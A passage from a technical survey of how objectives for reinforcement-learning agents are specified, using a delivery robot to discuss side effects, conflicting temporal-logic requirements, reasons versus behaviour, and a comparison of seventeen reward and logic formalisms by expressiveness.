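In the delivery task, the damage label covers only broken decorations, not scratched walls or blocked fire exits, so these side effects don't affect whether a run satisfies the formula. A discounted reward can encourage them. Suppose cutting a corner scratches the wall but saves two steps. With γ = 0.99, this raises the robot's return by about 2%, so the optimal policy scratches the wall on every run.

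*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a robot that might knock over a vase while moving a box. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but the robot could also damage the walls or short out a socket, and the designer can't list every possible kind of damage. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) points out that side effects often don't stop the agent from completing its task, and that such effects are hard to identify at design time. The robot may observe a scratch but have no information that scratches are bad.

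A general requirement can replace part of the list. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discusses comparing what happens when the robot acts with what would happen if it stood still. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies an agent that learns its true objective only after a delay, and shows that the agent should meanwhile preserve its ability to achieve a wide range of plausible objectives.

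Both ideas depend on what could happen under other policies, so an LTL formula over the usual labels can't express them, and a more expressive formalism helps. But the designer still has to decide which differences count, or which objectives are plausible. If the designer lists only deliveries as plausible objectives, the robot can still scratch the wall, because a scratch doesn't make any delivery harder.

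### When requirements conflict

Suppose a vase blocks the only corridor to the office. The formula G ¬damage ∧ F office is then false on every run, so every policy satisfies it with probability 0. All policies are therefore optimal, including one that breaks every vase and never goes to the office.

A designer can split the specification into several formulas and state how much each one matters. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) gives each formula a reward and finds a plan that maximises the total reward of the satisfied formulas, without solving a separate problem for every subset of them (ten formulas have 1,024 subsets). It assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (2023) addresses priorities among objectives when outcomes are uncertain.

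Adding rewards together and ranking goals by strict priority can lead to different choices. Suppose avoiding damage is worth 5, and delivering coffee and delivering mail are worth 3 each. If the robot has to break the vase to make either delivery, it earns 6 by breaking the vase and making both deliveries, and 5 by staying put, so it breaks the vase. If avoiding damage has strict priority, the robot stays put however many deliveries are waiting. But if every movement carries a tiny risk of damage, a robot with this priority never leaves its base.

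Neither method distinguishes degrees of violation within a formula. Once the robot has broken one vase, G ¬damage is false for the rest of the run, and breaking nine more adds no further penalty. The designer can avoid this by using a separate formula for each vase or a reward machine that penalizes each breakage. Both solutions were available in the formalisms the designer was already using, but the designer had to foresee the conflict.

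### Behaviour and reasons

Suppose two robots always knock before entering an office. One learned to knock because it was penalised for startling people, and the other because it was penalised for colliding with opening doors. If they choose the same actions with the same probabilities after every possible history, they have the same policy. Reward machines, temporal logics and hyperproperties apply only to a policy or the runs it produces, so they can't distinguish the robots. Modal and causal requirements can't either, because they add information about the environment, not about why the robot acts.

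One view is that a specification only needs to govern behaviour. Only the robot's actions affect the people in the office, and robots with the same policy treat them the same in every situation. A requirement about reasons would also be hard to check, because someone would have to identify the robot's reasons from its program.

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) bases an agent's moral decisions on normative reasons, which are considerations that count for or against an action. The agent may take only the actions that a theory built from these reasons permits. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) follows the philosopher John Horty's formal account of reasons and aims for an agent that reasons about its obligations and acts on them. In both cases, a specification that permitted the same actions could produce the same behaviour.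 The theory of reasons also explains why an action is permitted, and it might determine what is permitted in situations that nobody listed in advance.

Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, look for evidence of motives in behaviour. They argue that morally motivated behaviour should persist as the agent has to give up more for it. In their experiments, when helping required a greater sacrifice, agents whose reward took others into account reduced their help less than more self-interested agents did.

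The two views are closer than they seem if "the same behaviour" only means the same behaviour in tests. The knocking robots might pass every test and still have different policies. If the building's doors were replaced with curtains, for example, the robot that had learned to avoid collisions might stop knocking. Knowing its reason for knocking would help the designer predict this failure, which the tests had missed. But if the robots' policies agree on every possible history, their reasons can't help predict any difference in behaviour, and whether those reasons still matter is a moral question.

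## Seventeen formalisms placed in one order

No ranking of policies can separate two robots that have the same policy, even if they act for different reasons. But formalisms differ in the rankings they can produce. In a study first posted in 2023, Subramani and colleagues compare seventeen formalisms. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, including each formalism paired with itself, they determine whether, in every finite environment, the first formalism can produce every policy ranking that the second can. It can in 141 pairs and can't in the other 148.

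### The diagram in words

Some of the seventeen formalisms are equally expressive, so they fall into eleven groups. The paper draws these groups as a diagram, with arrows from each group to the ones just below it. In this table, ξ is a run, ρ is the occupancy measure of a policy π, and f is any function that returns a number.

| Group | What ranks π | Groups just below |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | expected discounted return J(π) | none |
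| Limit-average Markov reward | long-run average reward | none |
| LTL | probability that the formula is true | none |
| Reward machine | expected discounted return | Markov reward |
| Regularised objective | J(π) plus a term for the policy's randomness | Markov reward |
| Outer nonlinear reward | f(J(π)) | Markov reward |
| Function of a run; of one discounted return; of several discounted returns | E[f(ξ)] | reward machine, LTL, limit average |
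| Function of ρ; of the distribution over runs; of several expected returns | f(ρ) | function of a run, regularised objective, outer nonlinear reward |
| Function of the policy | f(π) | function of ρ |
| Ordering of occupancy measures; of distributions over runs; of lists of expected returns | any ordering of ρ | function of ρ |
| Ordering of policies | any ordering of π | function of the policy, ordering of ρ |

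The last group can express everything by definition, because the designer simply lists the ranking.

Any formalism that scores each run and averages the scores is at most as expressive as "function of a run". This also applies to formalisms that the study leaves out, such as LDLf, weighted automata and reward machines with a stack or counters, so adding memory never makes such a formalism more expressive than that group. Subramani and colleagues point out that if only finitely many runs are possible and the designer judges policies by the runs they produce, any ordering of policies that this group cannot express violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity or independence axiom. They wonder whether a designer gains much from being able to express such orderings, though someone who wants a robot to divide its parcels fairly between two offices would probably think so.

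### Five formalisms that cannot replace one another

Reward machines, LTL, limit-average rewards, regularised objectives and outer nonlinear rewards can each express an ordering that none of the other four can. The paper proves this pair by pair, which leaves open whether a formalism needs a different ordering for each comparison, but one ordering per formalism is enough. In three of the examples below, a robot travels forever between a coffee machine and an office, taking the north corridor with probability p on the way out and q on the way back.

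| Formalism | An ordering that the other four cannot express |
|---|---|
| Reward machine | The first round trip scores 2 for north then south, 1 for south then north, and 0 for the same corridor twice. A higher expected score is better. |
| LTL | The robot should at some point use each corridor in each direction. |
| Outer nonlinear reward | p and q should differ by at least ½. |
| Regularised objective | The robot chooses once among three corridors. The fewer corridors it might take, the better, whichever they are. |
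| Limit-average reward | The robot does one of three chores at its base, or leaves for good to do one of two better-paid chores elsewhere. Only long-run average pay counts. |

Reward machines cannot express the LTL and limit-average examples because discounted values change continuously with the policy. LTL cannot express the reward-machine and limit-average examples because a formula cannot give three deterministic policies three different values in a deterministic environment. Neither can express "p and q should differ by at least ½", because the value of a policy that randomises in both places is a ratio of polynomials in p and q, and such a ratio can't be constant over one region and lower over another.

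In the corridors, the value of a regularised objective or a limit-average Markov reward is a function of p plus a function of q. The effect of q therefore can't depend on p, but all three corridor examples require that it does. An outer nonlinear reward gives the same value to all policies with the same expected return. When the robot chooses among three corridors, some gamble between the corridors with the highest and lowest rewards has the same expected return as the middle one, so the objective can't rank that gamble below the middle corridor.

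### Packing a whole run into one number

The first main equivalence is that a nonlinear function of a single discounted return can express any function of a run. Suppose an environment has nine possible transitions, and the designer gives each a different reward from 0 to 8 and sets γ = 0.1. A run with rewards 3, 1, 4, 1, … has the return 3.141…, and no other run has the same return, because the digit 9 never occurs. A function f can therefore decode the run from its return and assign the run any score.

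With n transitions, the paper's construction needs γ below 1/n. On the office grid, with 432 state-action pairs and moves that never slip, γ must be below about 0.0023. A standard 64-bit number can then encode only about six steps of the run. The equivalence also depends on allowing any function f, even a discontinuous one. If f had to be continuous, the value would change continuously with the policy, and even F office could not be expressed. A designer who applies a square root or a logarithm to the return can therefore express much less than the diagram suggests. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge this and propose repeating the comparison with continuous functions, finite precision or a cap on the number of rewards.

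The second main equivalence concerns several expected returns. If each transition has its own reward, equal to 1 for that transition and 0 for all others, the expected returns are exactly the entries of ρ, so a function of these returns can be any function of ρ. For a stationary policy, ρ also determines the distribution over runs, because dividing ρ(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability that the policy takes action a there. The number of rewards is again impractical. The paper allows one for every triple of state, action and next state, or 108 × 4 × 108 = 46,656 for the office grid.

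### An ordering that no numbers can represent

Suppose a robot first passes a vase, which it leaves intact with probability p, and then delivers coffee with probability q. Its policy can set p and q to anything from 0 to 1. The designer ranks policies by p and uses q only to break ties. Two rewards and a rule for comparing them express this lexicographic ordering, but no function v(p, q) does:

1. For each p, v(p, 1) must be greater than v(p, 0), so there is a rational number between them.
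2. If p′ is greater than p, v(p′, 0) must be greater than v(p, 1). The intervals for different values of p therefore don't overlap, and their rational numbers are all different.
3. This would give a different rational number for every p between 0 and 1. But the rational numbers are countable and the values of p are not, so v can't exist.

This is why "ordering of ρ" is not below "function of the policy" in the diagram. "Function of the policy" is not below "ordering of ρ" either, because a function of the policy can distinguish two policies that differ only in a state neither visits.

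The proof needs uncountably many randomised policies. A finite environment has only finitely many stationary deterministic policies, and any ranking of them can be expressed by assigning each one a number. The same is true of policies whose probabilities a computer stores to a fixed precision, so the result has little practical effect.

### What the comparison assumes

The study covers only stationary policies, partly because common algorithms such as Q-learning produce them. Its negative results also hold for policies with memory, because a formalism that can't produce an ordering of the stationary policies still can't when there are more policies to rank, but some of its positive results don't carry over. Suppose one robot tosses a coin before every trip to choose between two corridors, and another tosses once and then always uses the same corridor. Both have the same occupancy measure,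 but a reward machine that rewards switching corridors gives reward only to the first. Orderings of ρ, near the top of the diagram, therefore can no longer express everything that reward machines, near the bottom, can. The paper doesn't settle how several pairs of formalisms compare for policies with memory. This matters especially for reward machines, because designers mostly use them for tasks that need memory.

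Restricting policies can also make an objective easier to express. If the robot meets the fork only once, no function of a run can express "go left with probability at least one half". If it keeps returning to the fork forever and its policy is stationary, the long-run share of left turns equals the probability of going left, so a single run is enough to determine whether the policy meets the threshold.

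The environments must also be finite, and the construction with γ below 1/n has no direct counterpart for a robot with continuous positions. A single environment is enough to show that one formalism can't express another, so the diagram doesn't show how often a designer would notice the difference. It also doesn't show how hard each objective is to optimise. Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise the formalisms at the top efficiently in general.

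### Whether reward machines are weaker than LTL

The diagram has no arrow between reward machines and LTL. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* calls reward machines less expressive than both LTL and automata on infinite traces, but it uses the trace test, under which this claim is correct for G F base.

But reward machines aren't strictly weaker than LTL, even on the trace test. A reward machine can give a reward of 1 when the robot first reaches the office after an even number of visits to its base, and no LTL formula defines that set of traces. Automata on infinite traces can define it, so the thesis's comparison holds for those automata. Li and colleagues note that, on finite traces, reward machines subsume both LTLf and regular expressions.

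The result differs again under the optimality test, and it depends on how the rewards are combined. Alur and colleagues proved that, with discounting, no reward machine handles F office for all transition probabilities. With limit-average reward, *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* provides a machine for every LTL goal. Authors also use "reward machine" for different devices. Some machines read only labels, while those of Subramani and colleagues read whole transitions. Kazemi and colleagues allow machines with probabilistic and nondeterministic transitions.

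### Separating tasks

The table below compares six formalisms on seven tasks. T stands for the trace test, O for the optimality test and R for the ranking test. For O and R, one specification must work for all transition probabilities, which is stricter than the rule in the seventeen-formalism study. The Markov reward depends only on positions and actions. The machines in the last column may read states and actions as well as labels.

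The strict rule matters most for discounted reward machines. In a single known environment, they pass the optimality test on the first three tasks by penalising every departure from a best policy.

| Task | Discounted Markov reward | Discounted reward machine | LTLf | LDLf | LTL | Limit-average reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the office without damage on the way | no (O) | yes (T), no (O) | yes (T) | yes (T) | yes (T) | yes (R) |
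| Reach the office after an even number of visits to the base | no (O) | yes (T), no (O) | no (T) | yes (T) | no (T) | yes (R) |
| Patrol for ever (G F base) | no (O) | no (O) | no (T) | no (T) | yes (T) | yes (O) |
| Retrace a path of any length | no (O) | no (T) | no (T) | no (T) | no (T) | no (T) |
| Rank three certain outcomes strictly | yes (R) | yes (R) | no (R) | no (R) | no (R) | yes (R) |
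| Reach the office with probability at least ½, with no preference above that | no (R) | no (R) | no (R) | no (R) | no (R) | no (R) |
| Always be able to return to the start | no (R) | no (R) | no (R) | no (R) | no (R) | no (R) |
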